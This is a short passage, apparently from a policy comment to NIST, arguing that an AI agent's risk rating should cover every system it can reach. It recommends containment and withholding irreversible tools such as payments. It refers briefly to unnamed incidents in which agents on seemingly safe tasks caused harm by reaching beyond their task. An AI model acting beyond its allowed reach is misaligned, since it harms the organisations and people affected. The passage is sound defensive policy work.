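A framework would also have to define "high-stakes", and these incidents suggest that the assigned task is a poor guide. The harm came from what the agents could reach, even though trying out random web pages and working on a benchmark in a closed environment both sound safe. Under SP 800-53, organisations already rate systems by the harm that a failure could cause. NIST could build on those ratings, but an agent's rating would have to cover every system it could reach.

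Containment is therefore necessary even for an agent with modest tasks. Withholding makes most sense for actions that containment can't make reversible, such as sending money or filing a police report. Withholding is also cheaper for a small company, which can't copy OpenAI's layers of isolation but can take away the agent's payment tool, have the agent prepare a list of checked invoices, and let a clerk make the payments.
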